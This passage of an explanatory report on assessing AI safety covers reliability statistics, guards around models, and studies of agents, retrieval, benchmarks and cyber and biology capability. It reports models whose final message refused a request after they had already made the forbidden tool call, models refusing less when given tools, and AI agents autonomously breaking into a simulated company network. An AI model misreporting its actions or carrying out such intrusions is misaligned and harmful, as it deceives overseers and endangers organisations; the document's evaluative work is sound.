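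Counting each summary separately makes the tool look safest, because the chance of death per summary is only one in 20 million after the safeguard. But the hospital will produce 73,000 summaries a year, and the ten-year total seems more useful to managers deciding whether to run the tool for that long. A supplier selling to 100 hospitals ought to count the deaths in all of them. MIL-STD-882E requires programmes to document their numerical definitions of probability, so readers can at least see which method each programme chose.

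The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist will stay as careful once the program is in use. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. If the pharmacist starts to rely on the program and catches only half of the remaining errors, a wrong dose will reach a patient every 200 days instead of every 1,000. If the prescribing record is wrong, the program will approve the dose, and a pharmacist who checks it against the same record may approve it too.

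Suppose a furniture shop uses the same model to write 200 product descriptions a day. One measurement in 1,000 is wrong, and an editor catches 90 per cent of the errors. A wrong measurement therefore appears on the website about every 50 days, as often as a wrong dose reached a patient before the hospital added its program. Usually, somebody returns a table that doesn't fit. This risk is rated 4A, frequent but minor, and managers can accept it after a review without adding a safeguard. If the shop started selling children's car seats, it would have to assess the tool again, because a wrong weight limit could kill a child.

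### How many tests would be enough?

The hospital could estimate the model's error rate by testing it, but strong claims need many tests. The safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 are a useful guide to how strong a claim might need to be. For a safety function that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, each level has a range for the average probability that the function will fail when needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the ranges in the first three columns below. The last column shows the number of trials without a failure needed for 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below the range's upper limit.

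| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 29 |
| 2 | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 299 |
| 3 | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 2,995 |
| 4 | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 29,956 |

The number of trials follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants enough trials that a system this bad would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time:

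(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the number of trials needed is roughly 3/*p*. For a limit of one in 1,000, that is about 3,000 trials, or 2,995 by the exact formula.

A system that meets its target can easily fail such a test. The hospital's checking program misses 5 per cent of wrong doses, which is better than the one-in-ten limit for SIL 1, but it has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. The model produces a wrong dose only every five days, so it would take 145 days to collect 29 and more than four years to collect 299. The hospital could plant wrong doses instead, but the result would mean little if the model's own mistakes were harder to spot. The comparison with SIL 1 is only illustrative, because the standard limits failures per hour for functions in frequent use, as the software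 company itemis explains.

Hardware engineers can often avoid thousands of trials because they know how often the parts fail. The 61508 Association gives the example of a system that closes two valves when the pressure in a process gets too high. It combines the failure rates of the sensors, controller and valves, allowing for faults that disable several parts at once, and gets a failure probability of 0.00129, which reduces the risk by a factor of 777. The factor falls to 295 if the calculation makes a larger allowance for those faults and assumes that annual tests miss some faults. Both results fall within SIL 2. A language model has no parts with known failure rates that an engineer could combine.

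### Why the tests must match the use

The formula works only if the trials are a random sample from the *operational profile*, the mix of inputs and situations the system will encounter in use. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and that the tester needs a correct way to tell success from failure. They say the usual benchmarks for AI systems are not statistically valid tests.

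Suppose the model gets one dose in 2,000 wrong for adults but one in 100 wrong for children. In a hospital where 5 per cent of patients are children, the overall error rate is about one in 1,000, the figure used above. In a children's hospital, the same model has an error rate of one in 100. The first hospital could halve its error rate by restricting the tool to adults, without improving the model.

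Without a defined use, there is no operational profile to sample tests from, so the model's probability of failure has no definite value, however many tests the developer runs.

### Why passing the tests does not earn a SIL

Passing 2,995 trials would not be enough to qualify a system for SIL 3, because IEC 61508 also requires stricter development methods at each higher level. The engineering company ABB says that showing a function meets its SIL is "far more than a quantitative exercise". Khlaaf calls the corresponding practice in software "production excellence".

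This requirement is useful because evidence about how engineers built a system makes its test results more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system runs for a certain number of hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of running that long again without failing. If the assessor has examined the design and is already 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, the same test supports a prediction over a period about ten times as long.

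Aircraft makers depend on this kind of evidence. An airliner's most serious failures should happen less than about once in a billion hours, and showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years with one aircraft. Nobody can examine a language model's weights and become 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, so the hospital has to rely much more on tests. Bloomfield and Rushby think that valid statistical testing might still be enough for some AI systems that need only modest confidence.

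### What the hospital would not know

Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods outside the scope of the 2023 paper and calls the probability of AI failures an open problem. The hospital could still estimate some of the rates it needs. If it checked 10,000 drafts by hand and found ten wrong doses, the true rate would probably be between five and 18 in 10,000. The pharmacist's success rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how people behave in real use, which testing the model alone would not show. The proportion of wrong doses that kill is harder still to estimate, and if it were one in 20 instead of one in 100, deaths would be five times as frequent.

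The estimates can also go out of date as the inputs change. The hospital might open a new ward, redesign its notes or start using a drug with unfamiliar units. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD from records of the conditions a system has encountered. Their software can then check whether new conditions are close enough to the recorded ones. They tested the method on artificial data and an aviation case. The method seems promising for systems whose conditions are numbers, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude. But a doctor's notes have no comparable list of measurements, and the records may contain few examples of the rare cases that matter most.

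Updates to the model cause a similar problem. Bloomfield and Rushby include software updates among the changes that an assessor has to address before using past performance to predict future performance. The hospital could collect another 2,995 drafts in 15 days, but somebody would have to check every dose. The supplier would also have to announce the update in advance and keep the old version running while this was done.

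The hospital is unlikely to know exactly what data the model was trained on. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a team training its own model can choose the data to reduce a hazard, for example by assigning race at random in the training records so that the model learns nothing from it. A team that builds on a ready-made language model cannot do this. It can change the patient's race in a test case and see whether the answer changes, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this weak evidence. Undisclosed training data also makes public tests less trustworthy, since it may include the answers. The hospital would do better to use its own unpublished records to test the model.

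### Putting a guard around the model

To address these difficulties, Bloomfield and Rushby propose designing the system so that its safety depends on the model as little as possible. Engineers have long done something similar with bought-in software whose quality they could not verify, by adding a *guard* that checks the untrusted part and can override it, as the safety cage did for the battery model.

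The clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An AI system can fly it, while a conventional navigation system checks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. The engineers don't have to understand the AI system if they can show that these conventional systems will detect when the aircraft reaches the boundary and turn it back.

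A guard needs reliable information that doesn't depend on the system it guards. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have had the same faulty information.

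The hospital's checking program is a good guard in this respect because it takes the correct dose from a prescribing record that the model did not write. It is also simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, if the model puts each dose in a fixed place where an ordinary program can find it.

The hospital might also ask a second language model to reread each draft. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a comparable arrangement in nuclear power stations, where the normal control system and a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits make emergencies rarer, but a separate shutdown system guarantees safety. The second language model could likewise reduce the number of errors that reach the checking program, but the hospital should not simply multiply the two models' error rates, because a badly written note could easily mislead both. Two systems that each fail once in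 10,000 demands fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent.

### Where no guard can be written

An ordinary program can't catch some errors. Suppose a scan showed a shadow on a patient's lung but the summary omits it, so the family doctor never arranges another scan. The hospital has no list of everything a family doctor needs to know about each patient. A program that could produce one would have to read the notes and judge what matters, which is the job the hospital gave to the model.

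General-purpose tools have this problem far more often. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of someone asking a language model to rewrite a text. The user may be improving their own writing in a foreign language or disguising plagiarism, and a guard that checks only the text can't distinguish these cases. They therefore want developers to provide connections that let companies building products add their own guards.

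When no guard is possible, changing the task may help. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own track instead of a shared road, so that it would not need AI to recognise other traffic. MIL-STD-882E also ranks eliminating a hazard through design above controlling it, and does not count any amount of training or warnings as elimination.

The hospital could follow this advice by having ordinary software copy the list of medicines from the prescribing record into the letter. The model would then never write a dose. This would eliminate the error in the hazard table, but not mistakes in the prescribing record. The model would still write the account of the patient's stay and could leave out the shadow on the lung. To catch that, a doctor would have to read the original notes as well as the summary, which would take up much of the time the tool was meant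 to save.

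## Do safety tests on the model alone predict safety in use?

The hospital would have to run its own tests, which takes time and staff. It would be much less work if the developer could test the model once and every customer could rely on the result. Recent studies have checked how well that would work by keeping a model's weights the same, changing the people who use it, the tools it can operate or the documents it receives, and seeing whether the result holds.

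### What people do with a model's answers

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. Patients who booked an appointment online with one of 117 doctors had a 50% chance of getting a link to a medical chatbot to consult before the visit. The comparison covers 11,666 completed visits.

The chatbot attached a caution to 88 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues link this pattern to the incentives of AI developers, who face more legal risk from recommending a drug than from recommending a test. Someone testing the model alone would probably count the cautions as safe behaviour.

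In the hospital, the chatbot's advice seems to have changed patients' treatment. Patients who received the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87 per cent, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, from a baseline of 23 per cent. Patients used the chatbot before only 17 per cent of these visits, so the estimated effects of using it are larger, at 27 and 16 points. The changes came mostly from doctors who said they were open to patients' views, and were largely absent among doctors who stressed their own authority.

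The chatbot's caution therefore carried over into use, but studying the model alone could not have shown whether that caution would make patients safer. Chen and colleagues cannot tell either, because some of the missing prescriptions may have been necessary and some of the extra tests pointless.

Professionals also differ in what they do with a model's answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions, without being told that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall but led them to rely on it when they should not have. It was right on about 86 per cent of the questions eligible for the study. A clinic could use that figure to estimate how often its doctors would see a wrong answer, but not how often they would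 accept one.

A model's ability can improve its users' performance. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for 34 students without it. But they were working on set cases, and medical students would know better than most patients which details matter.

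People in the middle of a task often leave out details that a test question would include. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) examined seven models' answers to questions that people asked while caring for a wound. One participant asked "Do I do it?" while washing their hands, and no one could answer that well without knowing which step they had reached. When the models saw only the conversation, on average 68 per cent of their answers contained an error. This fell to 63 per cent when the system also supplied the steps of the procedure, and to 55 per cent when it added a handout on care after surgery. Another language model marked the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. However, the seven models were the same throughout, and the error rate fell by 13 points because of the extra information the system gave them.

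### When a model can act

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and usually test whether they do so in chat. But many products are now *agents*, in which the model can use software tools, for example to look up a patient's record or transfer money. A refusal in chat predicts safety in these products only if the model also refuses to take the harmful action when it has tools.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight models whose weights are public. They gave each model the same harmful requests in several settings, changing only the instructions and tools around them:

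| Model | Refused in ordinary chat | Refused with tools available but told to reply in text | Refused when told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
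| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

Every model refused less often when it could act, and the drop varied so much that the chat results were a poor guide to which model was safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but with tools one refused a tenth of the requests and the other more than three-quarters. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is only about 0.24, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

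Rodríguez and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity. They could use it to tell which requests were harmful, whether or not the model had tools. But with tools, the internal signal of harm had to be considerably stronger before the model refused. So the problem seems to be less in detecting harm than in turning that detection into a refusal.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used requests from finance, health care, education and law, and found a similar gap in five open models, four of which Rodríguez and colleagues had not tested. They counted how often a model that had refused a request in chat made an unsafe tool call for the matching request. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B both refused about three-quarters of the harmful requests in chat, but Qwen made an unsafe call for 52 per cent of the requests it had refused, and Llama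 for 23 per cent. This comparison isolates the effect of the tools less well than the one by Rodríguez and colleagues, because the wording of the requests also changed.

Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10 per cent, but that figure is misleading. The model used a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama. A company that got the model to use tools more often could not assume that the rate would stay low.

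Larger commercial models show the same problem. Cartagena and Teixeira ran 17,420 trials on six of them in February 2026, in simulated workplaces from drug research to computer operations (*Mind the GAP*, 2026). In some trials, the model's final message refused the request although the model had already made the forbidden tool call, so somebody who read only the messages would have counted the trial as safe. When the instructions encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had made the forbidden call in 211 of the 266 trials in which it refused, or 79 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7 per cent.

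The instructions a company writes for its product made a large difference too. The table shows how often two of the models avoided every forbidden call:

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 31% |
| With a paragraph about checking authorisation and privacy | 95% | 73% |
| With a paragraph encouraging tool use | 74% | 16% |

So two companies could build products on GPT-5.2 and get very different results because of a few sentences of text. Cartagena and Teixeira also added ordinary software that blocked forbidden calls, similar to the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The models attempted these calls about as often as before, but leaked less personal data in all six cases.

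### When a model reads documents or gets more training

Many companies use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search system finds relevant documents and passes them to the model with the user's question. This might make answers safer, since the company can choose the documents.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave far more unsafe answers when they had the documents. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 per cent to 9.2 per cent. Harmful material in Wikipedia explains only a little of this increase, because the rate was still 7.9 per cent when the documents were harmless. One model wrote a misleading speech denying climate change using an article about why people deny it and how to answer them.

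Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of the questions without documents, but its rate rose to only 0.7 per cent with harmless documents. Although the two models had the same rate without documents, the other model's rate was about 11 times as high as Claude's with the same documents.

A change to the search system can also improve answers, though not for every model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studied questions that the available documents could not answer. When the search tool returned a message explaining why there was no answer, instead of irrelevant passages, the rate at which three agents reported having no answer rose from 24 to 84 per cent. For two agents built on the newer models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent. An instruction in the prompt worked better for these two, raising the rate to 17 per cent. The study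 concerns wrong answers rather than harmful requests, but it shows that a company cannot assume a safeguard that worked with one model will work with its replacement.

Companies can also *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on their own examples. This changes the weights, so the developer tested a different model from the one in the product. Search-R1, an agent in the same study, was trained further with rewards for exact answers and no credit for "unknown". It answered "unknown" in under 1 per cent of cases. An and colleagues also tested Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral without its safety training. When given no documents, Zephyr gave unsafe answers to 38.5 per cent of the harmful questions, compared with 8.7 and 20.5 per cent for two standard Mistral models. Neither study compared the same model before and after fine-tuning, so these results cannot show how much an ordinary company's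 fine-tuning would change a model's safety.

### What the tests measure

Some of the trouble comes from the tests themselves. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They compared them with the way engineers measure risk:

- 170 benchmarks (81 per cent) covered only known types of failure, with triggers chosen in advance.
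- 166 (79 per cent) relied mainly or wholly on a pass or fail for each answer.
- 143 (68 per cent) used isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply.
- 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of these gave a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative. Even if the counts are somewhat off, most of these benchmarks leave out severity, which is half of the engineers' definition of risk. They also provide little information about exposure, or how often people will encounter the failure.

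Yu and colleagues illustrate the effect of exposure with a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers who disclose a suicide attempt. Gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5 per cent of the time. But the researchers estimated that the potential harm from gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times greater, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use it. The estimate depends on rough guesses about usage, and it does not mean that an individual teenager is worse off with gpt-5.6-sol. The difference matters more to a regulator, who has to consider total harm.

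A high score can also hide a weakness that matters in a particular job. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models can sort reports of patient safety incidents. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both reached the right verdict in most cases, and a hospital that compared only their verdicts would have had little reason to prefer either. But GPT-5 almost never passed ambiguous cases to a person when it should have, while GPT-5.5 did much better.

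MLCommons, an industry consortium, is fairly clear about the limits of its general benchmark, AILuminate. The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 unpublished prompts in each language, covering 12 kinds of hazard from violent crime to bad health advice, and grades it from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons says the results can "inform purchasers". But the paper describing the method, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), says that people should read the results as measurements for specific hazards and uses, and that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety".

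The first version comes close to having a defined use. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, it assesses text conversations in English between a general chat model and a user who has little or moderate knowledge and is either malicious or vulnerable. This reasonably describes some of the users that the developer of a public chat app has to worry about. But it has little to do with a doctor who wants an accurate discharge summary, and a model could earn a high grade even if it regularly copied the wrong dose into those summaries. Each test is also a single prompt and reply, so the benchmark would miss problems that develop over a long conversation.

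The grades are also relative. MLCommons compares each chatbot with a reference based on two small open models that did well on the benchmark, and "Good" means a competitive level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot. Some chatbots could get this grade even if every chatbot on the market were too dangerous. Whether a "Good" chatbot is safe enough depends on how much risk is tolerable, and Khlaaf and West say no public body has answered that question.

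MLCommons lists results for bare models separately from those for complete systems, which may include filters and other safeguards. It also has a test in which users try to get around a system's restrictions. None of the 39 systems in an early version scored better on that test than on the ordinary one, so even within chat, a safety grade depends on how hard users try to get around the restrictions.

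### Where results do carry over

The best evidence for model-level tests comes from the study of retrieval. Most of the models became less safe when given documents, but their safety ranking changed fairly little, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. The simpler test also gave useful warning of failures, because many of the questions that produced unsafe answers from a model alone also did so when it had documents.

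Three of the 11 models were much less safe than the rest in both settings, and without them the correlation falls to about 0.55. That is still higher than the 0.24 for chat and tools, perhaps because a model with documents still answers questions in text, as it did in the test, while an agent has to take actions that the test didn't include. Comparing the two figures is risky, though, because the studies used different models. Seven of the eight models in the study of tools also refused at least 89 per cent of requests in chat, which left little room for their chat scores to differ.

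A model can also be safer than its rivals across several products. In Cartagena and Teixeira's trials with standard instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls more often than the other five models in all six fields:

| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Best of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 98% | 57% |
| Law | 94% | 54% |
| Drug research | 90% | 29% |
| Finance | 80% | 43% |
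| Education | 67% | 19% |
| Computer operations | 49% | 38% |

A company could have used the six models' results in any one of these products to pick the safest model for another. This is evidence that results carry over from one agent to another, but not that they carry over from chat to agents. Much of Claude's lead came from using tools less, since it made no tool call in 74 per cent of these trials. That was a safe way to handle harmful requests, but when the models did use a tool, each of the six made a forbidden call at least three-quarters of the time.

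These studies measured unsafe answers and actions in tests. They did not track real products to see whether those with safer models caused fewer injuries or smaller financial losses, which would be much stronger evidence.

### What a buyer can learn from a score

A company can use general safety scores to shortlist models, especially if its product will be set up much like the test. It can reasonably drop a model like Zephyr, which did badly whether or not it was given documents. Small differences between the leading models are much less useful, because a change of tools or instructions can easily outweigh them.

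To estimate the risk in its own product, the company needs several other numbers. Yu and colleagues give a rough example for a medium-sized service that might reproduce copyrighted text:

| Number needed | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Failure rate in a benchmark test of GPT-4 Turbo | 0.6% |
| Share of queries that try to cause this failure | 1% |
| Chance that a failure leads to a legal claim | 0.2% |
| Queries a year | 3.6 million |
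| Typical damages | $31,591 |

Multiplying these gives about $13,600 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000. Only the first number comes from testing the model, and it may be different in the product. If retrieval raised the failure rate thirtyfold, as it did for Llama-3-8B with harmful questions, the expected cost would be about $400,000 a year.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a minimum for the risk in use. This is a sensible precaution, but the actual risk can be lower because a filter or a guard can stop some failures before they hurt anyone. The company has to test the model and the safeguards together to find out whether it is lower.

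Such a test can be cheap and quick. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 in access fees on all their trials and finished them in two days. A company could run a similar test with its own tools and instructions, although it would first have to write realistic requests and decide which actions to forbid. Finding out what people do with the answers takes longer. The hospital in Sichuan studied more than 11,000 visits over a month and still could not tell whether its patients were better off.

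## Which dangers exist before anyone chooses a use?

The hospital in Sichuan could study its chatbot because it had chosen a specific use for it. A fraudster who uses a model to write deceptive emails also has a defined use, but will not assess its safety. This is a serious problem for the view that every safety assessment needs a defined use, because that view leaves most of the assessment to whoever builds the product, and nobody does it if the builder means to do harm. Harm can also start inside the developer's own laboratory, before there is a product or a customer.

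Engineers partly address this problem with the rule on reasonably foreseeable misuse, which requires the company behind a chat app to account for people who will ask it for help with fraud. But the rule covers only a maker's own product, not something new that a criminal builds from a model's downloaded weights. Only the developer or a public body could consider that danger in advance, and they would be assessing a model with no stated use. EU law classes some dangers of this kind as "systemic risk".

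### Why a model cannot recognise a phishing email

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that looking for misuse in the model rarely works. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say that a project deadline is close and the details are attached. Honest office workers send that message every day. The malicious part is the attachment, which the attacker never shows to the model. To avoid writing any phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all.

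Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, which may work better than lying. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts caused 50 times as much vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

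Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these are the email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses that companies have been improving for about 20 years. These work equally well against emails that people write. They think, as Leveson does about the valve, that we have to specify a context before a question about safety means anything.

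They admit a few exceptions. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included sexual images of adults who have not consented, but withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether someone has consented. They still think developers can reasonably block all nude images, because society would lose much less than if developers blocked all emails.

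That correction weakens the claim in their essay's title. It means a developer may reasonably build a refusal into a model even when the model cannot tell good requests from bad ones, if the bad ones are harmful enough and the good ones have little value. Whether to do so for hacking or virology then depends on how much harm the refusal would prevent and how much value it would lose, and the general argument about context is not enough to decide that.

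A developer can also control some of what happens outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company running a model on its own computers can review hundreds of queries from one account, which reveals far more about a user's intentions than a single request. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up this ability.

### When it helps to intervene in the model

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

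The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. O'Keefe discusses where to put a safeguard, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss where one can judge whether something is safe. A carmaker can fit a better brake without claiming that the brake is safe in every car. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless. O'Keefe seems right on the practical question of where to put safeguards, and developers have since put them in both places.

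OpenAI, for example, reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of getting Astra's help at least once, and a chance of over 99 per cent with the earlier model. But ten attempts from one account form a pattern that OpenAI can look for, and refusals give it more time to do so. It also makes the model more cautious for accounts that it considers higher risk. Neither refusals nor monitoring help much once the weights are public, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without an account that the company could monitor.

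### Breaking into a simulated company

In early 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that an AI system able to carry out a complex cyberattack from start to finish was something to watch for. They also reported that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. The technology has changed a great deal since then.

A *capability* is something a model can do, and is distinct from a hazard or a risk. It contributes to a hazard when the model is part of a system that can lead to harm, such as an agent with network access.

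The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models. Its hardest test so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not deliberately left a way in. In April, the best result had been one model breaking into a small, weakly defended network.

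Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI gave the models only the goal of taking control of the company's research computers. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI listed many ways in which the test differed from a real attack:

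| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public can get them to do |
| Automated protection was running, but nobody was watching for an attack or responding to it | Easier for the models |
| One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation | Easier |
| The software lacked the latest security updates | Easier |
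| A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services directly | Easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment | Unclear, since most companies' networks are very different |
| No person steered the models | Harder, since AISI thinks that human help, more money or better supporting software could improve the results |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs. The five hours in the title must refer to a run faster than the median. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs give 95 per cent confidence that the model would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time. This estimate applies only to this network in this condition, for the same reason that the hospital's tests have to match its patients.

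AISI measured a capability well, but the result does not show how likely any real company is to suffer such an attack, and AISI did not claim that it does. The result is also the kind of early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted from such tests. They had recommended that outsiders run the tests, because a developer that finds its own model can hack has to admit it is releasing something dangerous.

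*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, goes further and concludes that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", because the model consistently finds and exploits serious flaws. In the engineers' vocabulary, this moves from a capability to a risk without estimating how often anyone would attempt an attack. The conclusion is cautious and may well be right, but a hospital could not use it to work out its own risk.

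Irregular's scores also show why the lack of defenders in AISI's test matters. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. An attacker would need to evade detection much more against a company with people watching for attacks.

### Attacks on real organisations

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker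 no new capability.

This finding is evidence of a hazard that is already leading to incidents. It does not measure the risk, because Martin's report of it does not give the number of attacks, the number of organisations exposed or an estimate of losses. Three weeks earlier, officials had said that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true, since attackers may be using AI to exploit old flaws more often.

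AISI's test provides evidence about how often attacks succeed, and the NCSC's report about how often they are attempted. A company needs both numbers to estimate its risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose serious attackers try to break into a company once every 20 years and succeed one time in ten. The company then suffers a break-in about once every 200 years. If better models raise the success rate to one in two, break-ins happen about once every 40 years. If attacks also become so cheap that someone tries every two years, break-ins happen about once every four years.

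The NCSC's findings partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. If attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, the most useful defence is still for organisations to fix them, which has nothing to do with the model. But the findings also show why a developer's choices matter before anyone defines a use. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models trailed the best models in hacking by six to ten months, and its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a narrower gap. AISI warns that this may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. If it does, a capability that a company keeps behind safeguards today could be available without them in well under a year, so defenders would want to hear about it as soon as a tester finds it, without waiting to see how attackers use it.

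The NCSC responded to AISI's December result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), writing that the progress of frontier models changes the "risk calculus" for all organisations. That wording is about right because it leaves each organisation to assess its own risk.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about making pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen. They criticised an OpenAI study for testing only whether a model helped people find information.

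Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The participants' tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to have access to the internet only, and 77 to have access to the internet and the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

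| Result | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result. They may have helped with smaller steps, since the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and suggested the wrong materials for a harder task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

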